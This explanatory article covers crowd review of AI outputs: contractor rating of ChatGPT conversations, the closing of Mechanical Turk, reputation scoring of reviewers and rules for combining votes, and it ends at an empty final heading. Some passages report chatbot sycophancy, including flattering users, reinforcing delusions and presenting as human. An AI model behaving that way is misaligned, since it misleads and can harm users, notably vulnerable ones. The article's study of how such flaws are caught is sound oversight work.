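# Crowd review of AI outputs by reputation-weighted reviewers: how it works and where it fails

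## What crowd review of AI outputs is

Crowd review of AI outputs is a way of checking material from AI systems. Several people, called reviewers, judge the same item, and a consensus rule combines their judgments into one verdict. An item can be a chatbot's answer, an entry in a dataset, a benchmark question or a log of what an AI agent did on a computer. Reviewers may be paid workers, hired experts or volunteers. Many systems also compute a reputation score from each reviewer's past work and use it to decide who gets access to tasks, how much each person earns or how heavily each vote counts.

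Developers use crowd review because many of the qualities they want in a model have no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program compiles and prints the right output, but there is no comparable check for whether a reply to a distressed user was honest or flattered her into a bad decision. Without a right answer to look up, it is also hard to tell whether the reviewers judged correctly.

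### One conversation, from selection to use

One example is a project at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies. He drew on internal material, including instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system itself.

The item under review begins as an ordinary chat. Consumer ChatGPT plans allow training on conversations unless the user opts out, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. OpenAI runs the text through a model named Privacy Filter to remove personal details, but says the model misses some. The reviewer never sees a username, but a summary of the user's earlier chats sometimes appears above the prompt, and some summaries include the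 user's possible location.

How conversations are selected limits what review can find. If a dangerous kind of reply turns up in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one example, and a reviewer still has to notice it. The sample may also overrepresent some kinds of use. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI for a living, follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She graded real users' chats on how well the bot followed instructions and whether its tone was right, and many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. A reviewer could probably grade such chats for weeks without seeing one from a user in crisis.

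A chatbot can behave differently depending on how it is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, compared ChatGPT's chat interface with its API, the connection through which other software calls the model. It reports large differences in behaviour across 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Reviewers who grade only API output are therefore not grading what most people see.

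A contractor on Project Lily picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, and summarises what she thinks the user wants. She then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. The summary would let a later checker see whether a strange score came from bad judgment or from misreading the request.

The instructions call for replies that grasp the user's intent, help accurately and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as a human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Warmth and candour can conflict. If a user announces that he is quitting his job to sell a product nobody has yet bought, ChatGPT could just congratulate him on his courage, or it could also ask how he will pay the rent. Reviewers decide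 how much warmth is appropriate, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

Under one guide, reviewers must escalate conversations that raise "potential safety concerns". Cox also distinguishes the project from OpenAI's separate practice of reviewing chats when it detects users who plan to hurt other people. Project Lily is thus mainly a quality-rating operation, and escalation depends on contractors recognising dangerous conversations while they are busy scoring tone.

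In a full crowd design, several reviewers judge the same item without seeing each other's votes. This independence matters because a second opinion that copies the first adds no information. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a small example of this design, two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every conversation, giving three judgments per item. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was rated less sycophantic than the older ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

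A judgment often consists of a number and a reason. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of grading chatbot replies, describes scores from 1 to 5, each with a written justification. The managers wanted reviewers to copy the justifications word for word from the scoring guide. This makes the records uniform but less informative, since two reviewers can paste the same sentence for different reasons.

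A consensus rule then combines the reviewers' scores. If three reviewers give a reply 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3 and the median is 4, so the choice of rule changes the result even before anyone weights the votes by reputation. No one can tell from either number why the third reviewer scored the reply so low. That reviewer may be a contractor who was clicking at random, or the only one of the three who saw that the reply had endorsed a delusion.

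Someone has to settle cases like that. International Business Times Australia reports that some reviewers on OpenAI-related projects audit other contractors' work. The graders in *I Work in Hollywood* took difficult cases to daily Zoom office hours under a 22-year-old project manager. Whoever settles disputes in effect defines the right answer. If those rulings feed into reputation scores, a reviewer whose supervisor wrongly overrules her loses standing.

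How much harm a mistaken verdict does depends heavily on how the verdict is used. In an account of how it trains ChatGPT, OpenAI describes two steps that can draw on human judgment. The company first trains a model on ideal responses, some of which people wrote. It then has the model write replies, rates them with "reward signals from a variety of sources" and adjusts the model towards the replies that score well. A common source of such signals is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the scores reviewers would give. With a reward model, developers can use a limited number of human ratings to score a vast number of replies that no human reads, but the scores also reflect the reviewers' habits. Scattered errors in the ratings partly cancel out during this training, but a widespread fondness for flattery among reviewers does not.

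When reviewers give a wrong verdict on a benchmark question, the answer key is wrong and penalises every model that answers correctly. A flaw they miss in an updated model before launch reaches the public, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. The documents on Project Lily do not identify the model its ratings train, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's findings.

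### Who the reviewers are

For most of its history, crowd review relied on open microtask markets, websites where anyone with an approved account could do small jobs for small payments. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Customers, known as requesters, posted tasks such as labelling an image or transcribing a recording, usually for a few cents each. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites Amazon's documentation for a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though that count is not recent. Requesters could restrict a job to "Master Workers", an early and fairly crude use of reputation.

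The market's system for disputes was even cruder. Requesters had 30 days to decide whether to approve and pay for a piece of work, and Amazon Mechanical Turk told workers that Amazon took no part in the decision. Krystal Kauffman did this work full time and later organised with the worker group Turkopticon. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems the group dealt with. A rejection could mean either that the worker was careless or that the requester's own answer was wrong.

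Amazon closed its Mechanical Turk marketplace on 30 September 2026. It had stopped taking new customers on 30 July, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported, and announced the full closure in late August, giving workers about a month's notice. Requesters can still approve work and pay bonuses until 30 October, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). The closure also removes Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that developers used to label data and to have people review model output.

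Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" and, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), named no official replacement. The evidence fits a mix of causes better than the idea that AI made human judges unnecessary. Models took over some of the simple tasks, many of the workers had begun using AI to do the rest, and rival firms drew away both workers and customers. The Next Web reports that demand for human judgment grew, but buyers moved to curated and expert workforces.

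Companies that supply vetted experts now provide much of that judgment. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the largest. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting platform and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, with pay of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. Mercor's job listing *PhD Student / Graduate* offers humanities PhDs $40 to $45 an hour to write prompts and review model answers. Project Lily also runs through Mercor, which finds people for it through the recruiting firm Crossing Hurdles. One North American reviewer on the project reported earning more than $50 an hour.

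Models improved quickly at software because each attempt could be tested immediately by running the code. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in their fields, according to 凤凰网. Reviewers and models can then both be held to those standards.

The term "expert" still calls for some caution. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* repeats Mercor's claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and describes the entry test, a video interview run by an AI avatar. Passing that test is weak evidence that a reviewer is an expert on the particular item she is given. Katya joined Mercor as a copywriter and spent two days writing model answers before the project stopped. Some days later she received an offer to grade strangers' chats, with the induction call due 45 minutes after she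 signed. Other contractors stay on one project for months, but a reviewer who changes projects every few days builds up very little record on any of them from which to calculate a reputation score.

The expert workforces are still crowds. One document behind the International Business Times Australia report indicates that some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. No manager knows that many people's strengths, so managers have to rely largely on scores and rules to weigh their work.

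Volunteers on public platforms do a third kind of crowd review. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note only when volunteers who usually disagree rate it helpful. Volunteers cost little and there can be many of them, but they choose what to review, and the organiser cannot withhold pay from careless ones.

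In token-based networks, a reviewer deposits cryptocurrency before voting and forfeits some of it if the network later judges the vote wrong. Anyone who can afford the deposit can usually take part, so these networks rely on this payment rule to control quality, which vendors try to do through interviews.

### Measuring reviewers, and why agreement is not accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer performs in any crowd. The catch rate is the probability that the reviewer flags a flawed item, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer flags a sound one. Both are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't distinguish flawed items from sound ones.

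When flaws are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are flawed, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She flags 40 of the 50 flawed replies and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Fewer than a third of her 135 flags point to a real flaw, although both of her rates look respectable. Someone then has to check all 135 flagged replies to find the 40 that are flawed.

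An organiser can estimate these rates with gold questions, which are items with a known answer mixed into the ordinary work so that reviewers cannot tell which ones they are. The share of flawed gold questions that a reviewer flags estimates her catch rate, and the share of sound ones she flags estimates her false-alarm rate. The method is weaker for flaws like sycophancy than for a wrong sum or date, because the gold answer is itself somebody's earlier judgment, usually that of a senior reviewer or a small panel. A high score then shows that the reviewer finds the flaws the organisers already knew how to describe.

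Gold questions take a lot of work to write, so organisers often rely on agreement instead, reasoning that two reviewers who give the same verdict may both be right. But careless reviewers can easily agree when most items are fine. If 950 of 1,000 replies are fine, a reviewer who passes all 1,000 without reading them is correct on 950, agrees perfectly with anyone who does the same, and misses all 50 bad replies.

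Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for part of this problem. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two reviewers would reach if each handed out verdicts at random, at his or her usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers each mark 95% of items safe, by chance they both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for a total agreement of 90.5%. If their observed agreement is 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. For 1,000 items, the counts are as follows.

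| | Second reviewer: safe | Second reviewer: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: safe | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| First reviewer: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The 92% comes almost entirely from the 910 items that both reviewers passed. They hardly agree on the items that matter, since the second reviewer confirmed only 10 of the 50 replies that the first marked unsafe. If each had marked half the items unsafe, 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Percentage agreement therefore means very little without knowing how often the reviewers flag items.

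Low agreement shows that two reviewers cannot both be accurate. If exactly 50 of those 1,000 replies are truly unsafe, the reviewers' average catch rate is at most 60%, because their flags overlap on only 10 replies. High agreement, however, does not show that they are accurate. Two reviewers who both mistake flattery for warmth will pass the same sycophantic replies and flag the same blunt ones, and their kappa can be 1.

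## How a reviewer's reputation is scored

To score a reviewer's reputation, an organiser uses her past work to estimate how well she will judge the next item. The evidence can be the share of her work that clients accepted, her answers to gold questions, or how often she agreed with other reviewers. If she has no past work, the organiser has to rely on credentials such as a degree. These measures assess different things, so a reviewer can do well on one and badly on another.

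### The share of work that clients accepted

Mechanical Turk used the simplest measure, an approval rate, which was the percentage of a worker's submitted assignments that requesters had approved. Requesters could exclude workers below a chosen rate, such as 95%, from a task. According to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, the rate stayed at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, because a single rejection would otherwise lower a new worker's rate by many percentage points. The platform also approved work automatically if the requester took no action within 30 days, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). A worker could therefore have a perfect rate even if no one had checked her work.

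Rejections were not much more reliable as evidence. If a worker has 1,000 approvals and no rejections, and a requester with a faulty answer key rejects her next 50 assignments, her approval rate falls to 95.2%. She then needs 1,450 consecutive approvals to get back to 98%. *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a Turkopticon petition to Amazon, asked for a cap. When a requester rejected all the work, only a limited number of rejections per day, such as the first ten, would count towards a worker's rate.

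The approval rate did give some indication of work quality at the very top of its range. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) paid workers with different records to do two language tasks and compared their answers with existing labels. In the harder task, workers had to find every mention of two particular people or things in a document. Fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99% reached the score the researchers considered a good effort. In a follow-up restricted to workers with rates of 99% or above and at least 1,000 approvals, 60 out of 92 reached it. Even a rate of 98% was therefore a bad sign, and about a third of the workers who met the stricter requirements still missed the score.

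An approval rate also combines every kind of job a worker has done. *CDAS* (2012), which describes a system for analysing data with help from crowd workers, found that approval rates did not match workers' accuracy on its own tasks. One reason it gives is that the same person's accuracy may vary widely from job to job.

### Why acceptance rates and ratings inflate

Approval rates cluster near 100% because a rejection saves the requester a few cents and may bring complaints. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) notes that many requesters never reject even terrible work because they want to avoid those complaints, and it puts typical approval rates on Mechanical Turk above 97%, whatever the quality of the work. Approving bad work also does the requester little harm, since the harm falls mostly on whoever relies on the worker's rate next.

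Star ratings drift upwards in a similar way. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. A working-paper version attributes at least 35–45% of the rise it studied to raters applying lower standards, rather than to buyers becoming happier.

One explanation for the drift is a feedback loop. Raters do not want to harm the person they rate, so they leave a score a little above average. This raises the average, and a score that used to look respectable now looks like a warning. Giving that score does more harm than before, so raters avoid it too. In one feedback system, raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public, which supports this explanation. A manager who rates contractors at a data vendor probably feels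 the same pressure if a mediocre score can end somebody's contract.

Boomerang is a reputation system designed to make raters bear the consequences of their own ratings. A Stanford research group built it on an experimental marketplace called Daemo. A requester rates each worker as below, at or above expectations. When she posts her next task, the workers she rated highest get access first, and the task opens to the next group only when work slows to a set fraction of its peak pace, such as 30%. If she gives a careless worker top marks out of kindness, he gets early access to her next task and does more of her work. Workers also rate requesters, and each worker's ratings determine whose tasks appear at the top of his list.

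Gaikwad and colleagues tested whether these consequences made ratings more honest. They recruited 35 requesters and gave half an ordinary rating form and the other half Boomerang. In the Boomerang group, a highly rated worker was twice as likely as normal to appear in the next task, and a poorly rated one was half as likely. Each requester then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times. These picks had no consequences. If the ratings reflected the requester's real opinions, they should predict her picks.

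Guessing would get about 3.3 of the ten picks right. Picks based on the ordinary ratings were right 3.9 times, hardly better than guessing, and those based on Boomerang ratings were right 4.6 times. Requesters using the ordinary form gave the top mark in 15.2 of 21 ratings on average, so their ratings did little to distinguish between workers. Requesters using Boomerang gave it in 8.7. In a parallel experiment, in which 42 workers rated requesters, Boomerang raised the number of correct predictions from 4.5 to 5.6.

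Boomerang also shows each worker how often a requester rejects work from people with similar ratings. A requester who rejects too much good work drives good workers away, and one who accepts everything attracts people looking for easy money. In one test, 12 requesters reviewed submissions that the researchers had already marked as correct or incorrect. Those who knew about the display made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. Workers also seem to react to the display. In a test with 40 workers, 75% of the tasks they completed were for requesters with rejection rates of 3% or less.

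These are good results for a change to a rating form, but the samples were small and the requesters had no continuing business on Daemo to protect. The incentive depends on the rater and the worker meeting again, so a requester with a single task, or a project manager whose contractors move on after a few days, has little reason to rate honestly. Boomerang also makes ratings more honest without making them more correct, so a client who mistakes flattery for warmth would get more reviewers who make the same mistake.

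### What gold questions can show

A score from gold questions does not depend on how generous a client is, but a few questions provide little evidence about one person. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) gives the example of a worker who makes one mistake in three tasks. The best estimate of her error rate is one third, the same as for someone who made mistakes at that rate over many more tasks, but she may just have been unlucky. An organiser who dismisses people on such evidence loses good workers and gets a bad reputation among the rest.

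A Beta distribution makes this uncertainty explicit by describing how plausible each possible accuracy is, from 0 to 1. Before the reviewer has answered anything, the organiser can treat every accuracy as equally plausible, an assumption known as a uniform prior and written Beta(1, 1). If she then answers $c$ gold questions correctly and $w$ wrongly, the distribution for her accuracy $\theta$ becomes

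$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(c+1,\; w+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{c+1}{c+w+2}.$$

If a reviewer gets 18 out of 20 items right, a uniform prior gives a Beta(19, 3) distribution for her accuracy. Its mean is about 0.86, and there is a 95% probability that her accuracy is between roughly 0.70 and 0.97. For a colleague who gets 16 out of 20 right, the range is 0.58 to 0.92, so the organiser cannot confidently say which of the two is better.

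More questions help, but slowly:

| Gold questions answered | Correct | Mean | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.06 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

The uncertainty is greater for the catch rate, which is usually what matters for safety. Suppose 10 of the 20 gold questions were flawed and 10 were sound, and the reviewer passed all the sound ones but caught only 8 of the flawed ones. Her overall score is still 18 out of 20, but her catch rate is based on only the 10 flawed questions. Its interval runs from 0.48 to 0.94, so she might be missing half of the flaws.

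Platforms often apply a pass mark without accounting for the uncertainty in a reviewer's measured accuracy. In the evaluation for *SemStyle* (2018), a project on generating image captions, the labelling platform CrowdFlower required workers to get at least 70% of gold questions right. With only ten gold questions, a reviewer whose true accuracy is 60% would pass such a test 38% of the time by luck, and one whose true accuracy is 80% would fail it 12% of the time. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) developed methods for calculating confidence intervals for workers' error rates and used them to decide whom to remove. An organiser can then wait to remove a reviewer until even the lowest error rate in the reviewer's interval is too high.

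Waiting costs money because the organiser pays reviewers to answer gold questions whose answers it already knows. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 400 labels would answer 20 gold questions, about 5% of her workload. This may be enough when the organiser is averaging many people's estimates, but the interval for any one person would be as wide as the one in the first row of the table.

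Gold questions quickly become expensive when the reviewers are experts. If each question takes 15 minutes and the reviewer earns the $40 an hour that Mercor offered humanities PhDs, then 100 questions cost $1,000 for that reviewer's time alone. When a worker fails, the organiser may also have to pay someone else to redo the item. Mechanical Turk had a setting, described in Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies*, that could automatically open a task to one more worker if the first scored too low on the known answers.

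Someone also has to write correct gold questions. In *SemStyle*, the researchers revised or removed a few that workers kept failing. The platform never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how much work each person could do. Reusing a small pool takes less work, but workers learn to spot the repeats. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify gold questions and answer them more carefully than the rest. If they do, the score overstates their accuracy on ordinary questions.

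The crowd can supply more gold questions. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) suggests starting with a small set and having several workers label each of the rest, because any one worker may be wrong. *SemStyle* similarly added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This saves work, but a reviewer's accuracy on those questions measures only her agreement with three earlier workers.

### Separate skills, old evidence and newcomers

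A single score assumes that a reviewer who is good at one kind of item is good at others. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (Dwarakanath, Shrikanth and colleagues, 2016) points out that the worker with the best reputation in Java may not be the right person for a programming task that requires knowledge of insurance. Likewise, a reviewer who reliably finds mistakes in a chatbot's arithmetic may not notice a dangerous drug dose.

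Scoring each skill separately would solve this, but each skill needs its own gold questions. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (2018) estimates a worker's accuracy separately for each type of item, where the type depends on the true answer and on a sensitive attribute of the item. Every worker therefore has to answer gold questions of every type. An organiser who wants catch rates and false-alarm rates in five subjects needs to cover ten types. At 20 questions per type, each reviewer would answer 200 gold questions, and each estimate would still be about as uncertain as in the 18-out-of-20 case.

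Old evidence raises a similar trade-off. Reviewers improve, get bored or start pasting items into a chatbot, so last year's record may be a poor guide. Boomerang deals with this through exponential weighting, in which each new rating $x_t$ moves the score $R$ by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$R_t = (1-\alpha)R_{t-1} + \alpha x_t.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a rating keeps about 12% of its influence after 20 newer ones. The score can therefore follow a change in the reviewer's work, but however long her record grows, the random error in the score is still about as large as in a plain average of her last 19 ratings. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the score steadier but slower to show that she has stopped reading.

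Newcomers have no record, so the organiser has to choose a starting score for them. Mechanical Turk gave them a perfect score. Boomerang starts them at 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below "meets expectations", so that a bad first rating does not shut them out. But a generous starting score lets a poor reviewer escape her record by opening a new account. A cautious organiser might rank reviewers by the lower end of their intervals. A newcomer with three correct answers out of three has an interval that starts at 0.40, so she would rank well below the reviewer with 18 out of 20. She may then never receive enough work to catch up.

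Many requesters on Mechanical Turk avoided newcomers by requiring a minimum number of approved tasks, commonly 5,000. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* calls the work needed to reach that minimum "qualification labour". It estimates from workers' posts on Reddit that reaching 5,000 took about 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week, mostly on badly paid tasks. In its experiment, lowering the threshold to 2,500 did not reduce quality much. The study favours a short paid trial that is open to almost everyone, followed by an invitation to those who do well. The trial costs the organiser money, but it tests people on the work they will do.

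A platform can also base a new reviewer's starting reputation on credentials, such as a passed exam or membership of an institution. These don't show how carefully she reads each chatbot reply when she reviews hundreds a week. Dwarakanath and colleagues point out that workers typically declare their own credentials and experience and can lie about them, although some vendors run thorough background checks.

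*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a platform on which participants write secret tests for AI models and review each other's tests. Reviewers would start with a neutral score, while test writers would start with a bonus for evidence such as a university email address, a Google Scholar profile or an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even when verified, such credentials may prove very little. A university email address makes it more likely that a chemist works in a chemistry department, but it is weak evidence that she writes good test questions.

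### Agreement with other reviewers

A reviewer's agreement with the majority is easy to measure, since the organiser needs only the votes already cast. It can also be a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. Suppose each item has two possible verdicts, the majority is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the majority's. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will then agree with the majority on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 58%. The more accurate reviewer therefore scores higher, but the calculation fails if the majority is often wrong or if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

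For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts and comments as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers for each text. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, but turned to agreement between workers after approval rates proved an inadequate guide to quality. In test batches with their best settings, 79.8% of labels matched the majority label for the text. This fell to 74.6% and 71.0% in the first two full batches.

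The researchers found that a few prolific workers were submitting labels without reading the texts, either at random or in a fixed pattern. They suggest that these workers had passed the approval filter because requesters are often reluctant to reject work.

One study scored workers by their Majority Agreement Proportion, the share of a worker's labels that match the majority label of the other workers on the same text. It flagged anyone below 0.25 as malicious and had other people redo their work, which raised agreement in two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches, it admitted only workers who scored at least 0.5 and had labelled at least 20 texts.

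The rise in agreement is partly automatic, because the rule removes the people who disagree most. The rise also did not last. Agreement across the whole production run was 74.0%, about the same as in the first bad batch. The researchers then discarded texts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, which raised agreement to 80.4%. They considered those texts truly ambiguous, which is plausible, but dropping them would raise agreement whether or not the remaining labels were right.

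The cut-offs are also less strict than they look. A worker who picks one of three labels at random will match the majority about a third of the time, which is above 0.25, so the lower cut-off mainly excludes workers who keep choosing a rare label. The upper cut-off should exclude workers who label at random, but "neither" was the majority label for 77.9% of the texts in the final dataset. A worker who marked every text "neither" without reading it would score about 0.78 and stay on the approved list. The method probably removed some of the worst workers, but it cannot distinguish a careful reader from someone who always picks the most common label.

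PeerBench would reward reviewers whose scores agree with the group's. At least three reviewers give each test a quality score of −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the test's final quality is the average of these scores, weighted by each reviewer's reputation. A reviewer's reputation is the Pearson correlation between her scores and the final scores, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the two rise and fall together. Reviewers with high reputations get priority in reviewing new tests, and those whose reputations stay low may face penalties or removal.

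Because this formula uses correlation, it ignores a reviewer's overall leniency. A reviewer who scores every test one point above the consensus still has a perfect correlation of 1. The larger problem is that the proposal is circular. The crowd's verdict determines who counts as a good reviewer, and those reviewers then have more influence on the verdict.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start with equal weight and review four tests. Ana and Ben both give scores of 2, 1, 0 and 2. Chloe gives the same scores except for a −1 on the first test, because only she noticed that its answer key is wrong. The average scores are 1, 1, 0 and 2. Ana's and Ben's scores each have a correlation of 0.85 with these averages, and Chloe's have a correlation of 0.63. If these correlations become the reviewers' weights and the three disagree in the same way on another flawed test, its weighted average will be about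 1.19, compared with 1 under equal weights.

Chloe can protect her reputation by giving flawed tests the same scores as Ana and Ben do, which discourages reviewers from reporting flaws that others are likely to miss. She may not have to guess those scores, since PeerBench shows a test's existing reviews to its other reviewers. PeerBench publishes each test after retiring it, so an outsider might later notice the wrong answer key. But the reputation formula compares Chloe only with the consensus, so a later correction would not restore her score.

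## How votes are combined into a verdict

Majority vote is the simplest consensus rule and treats every reviewer alike. More complex rules give extra weight to reviewers with good records, or estimate each reviewer's reliability from the votes themselves. An organiser looking for rare flaws must also decide how many flags an item needs before anyone acts on it, and this threshold can matter more than the weights.

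### Majority vote and Condorcet's theorem

Suppose three reviewers each have an 80% chance of judging an item correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers, the figure is 94.2%.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. It applies to independent votes between two possible verdicts. If each voter is right more than half the time, adding voters two at a time makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the same additions lower its accuracy toward zero.

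Going from three reviewers to five shows why. Two new votes can change the verdict only if the first three reviewers split two to one. The majority is wrong by one vote on 9.6% of items, and both new reviewers are right 64% of the time, so they correct a wrong verdict on about 6.1% of all items. The majority is right by one vote on 38.4% of items, and both new reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, so they overturn a correct verdict on about 1.5% of all items. The difference is the gain of 4.6 percentage points.

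For flaw-finding, the theorem has to hold on flawed items alone, where a reviewer's chance of being right is her catch rate. Suppose 5% of items are flawed, and each reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Each is right on 95.1% of all items but wrong on most of the flawed ones. A majority vote of three reviewers catches only 35.2% of the flaws, and a majority vote of five catches 31.7%. Overall accuracy with three reviewers still rises to 96.6%, because the vote removes nearly all the false alarms, so an organiser who tracked only accuracy would miss the drop in flaws caught.

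Real crowds also tend to gain less from extra votes than the theorem predicts. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, a benchmark of methods for learning from crowd labels, give error rates for five datasets before and after majority voting:

| Task | Labels per item | Wrong labels | Wrong after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.5 | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| Animals in photographs | 5.0 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
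| Genre of music clips | 4.2 | 44.0% | 30.3% |
| Topic of news articles | 3.0 | 40.4% | 35.5% |
| Scenes in photographs | 2.5 | 26.0% | 23.7% |

If five independent reviewers were each wrong about 20.9% of the film reviews, their majority would be wrong about only 6.5%. The actual figure was 11.0%, probably because some sentences mislead most readers, and extra votes do not correct shared errors. Two votes per item are hardly better than one, since two reviewers who disagree produce a tie. When Herde and colleagues kept two random labels for each film review, voting reduced the error only from 20.8% to 20.6%.

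### Giving better reviewers more weight

Majority vote makes sense if reviewers are about equally good. If they are not, the organiser can weight each vote, and probability theory determines what the weight should be.

Assume for now that an item is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that a reviewer is right with probability $p$ on both kinds. If she flags the item, she does so with probability $p$ if it is flawed and $1-p$ if it is sound. Her flag therefore multiplies the odds that the item is flawed by $p/(1-p)$, and a pass divides the odds by the same amount. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, their effects multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

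$$\ln\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{votes})} = \sum_{\text{flags}} w_i - \sum_{\text{passes}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the organiser knows every reviewer's accuracy, no rule is right more often than choosing the side with the greater total weight. This long-established result is the starting point for *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025), which points out that a reviewer's weight depends only on her own accuracy, so it stays the same when other people join or leave the panel.

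A reviewer with an accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, and one with an accuracy of 0.70 has a weight of 0.85. The better reviewer therefore outvotes three of the less accurate reviewers, whose combined weight is 2.54, but four outvote her with 3.39. These totals also give the strength of the verdict. If she flags an item that two of the others pass, the probability that it is flawed is about 78%. If four pass it, the probability falls to 39%.

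A reviewer who is right exactly half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right less often has a negative weight, so her flag counts as a reason to pass the item. That may suit a badly calibrated sensor, but few organisers would want to rely on a person being consistently wrong. They can avoid this by setting negative weights to zero.

Weighting can leave some reviewers with no influence on the verdict. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five reviewers with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The last has a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the other four combined, so her vote always decides the verdict. The panel is then right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under majority vote. The organiser still pays the other four reviewers, whose votes would be useful for noticing if her accuracy fell.

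Some systems instead make the weight proportional to reputation. *Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms*, a proposal for collecting labels from imperfect annotators, does this with a separate reputation for each subject. If reputation equals accuracy, a panel of three choosing between two verdicts will reach the same result as an unweighted majority vote. Reviewers who are better than chance have weights between 0.5 and 1, so any two outweigh the third. The 0.95 reviewer would lose to two colleagues at 0.70, even though the evidence favours her verdict.

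### How uncertainty in a score affects the weight

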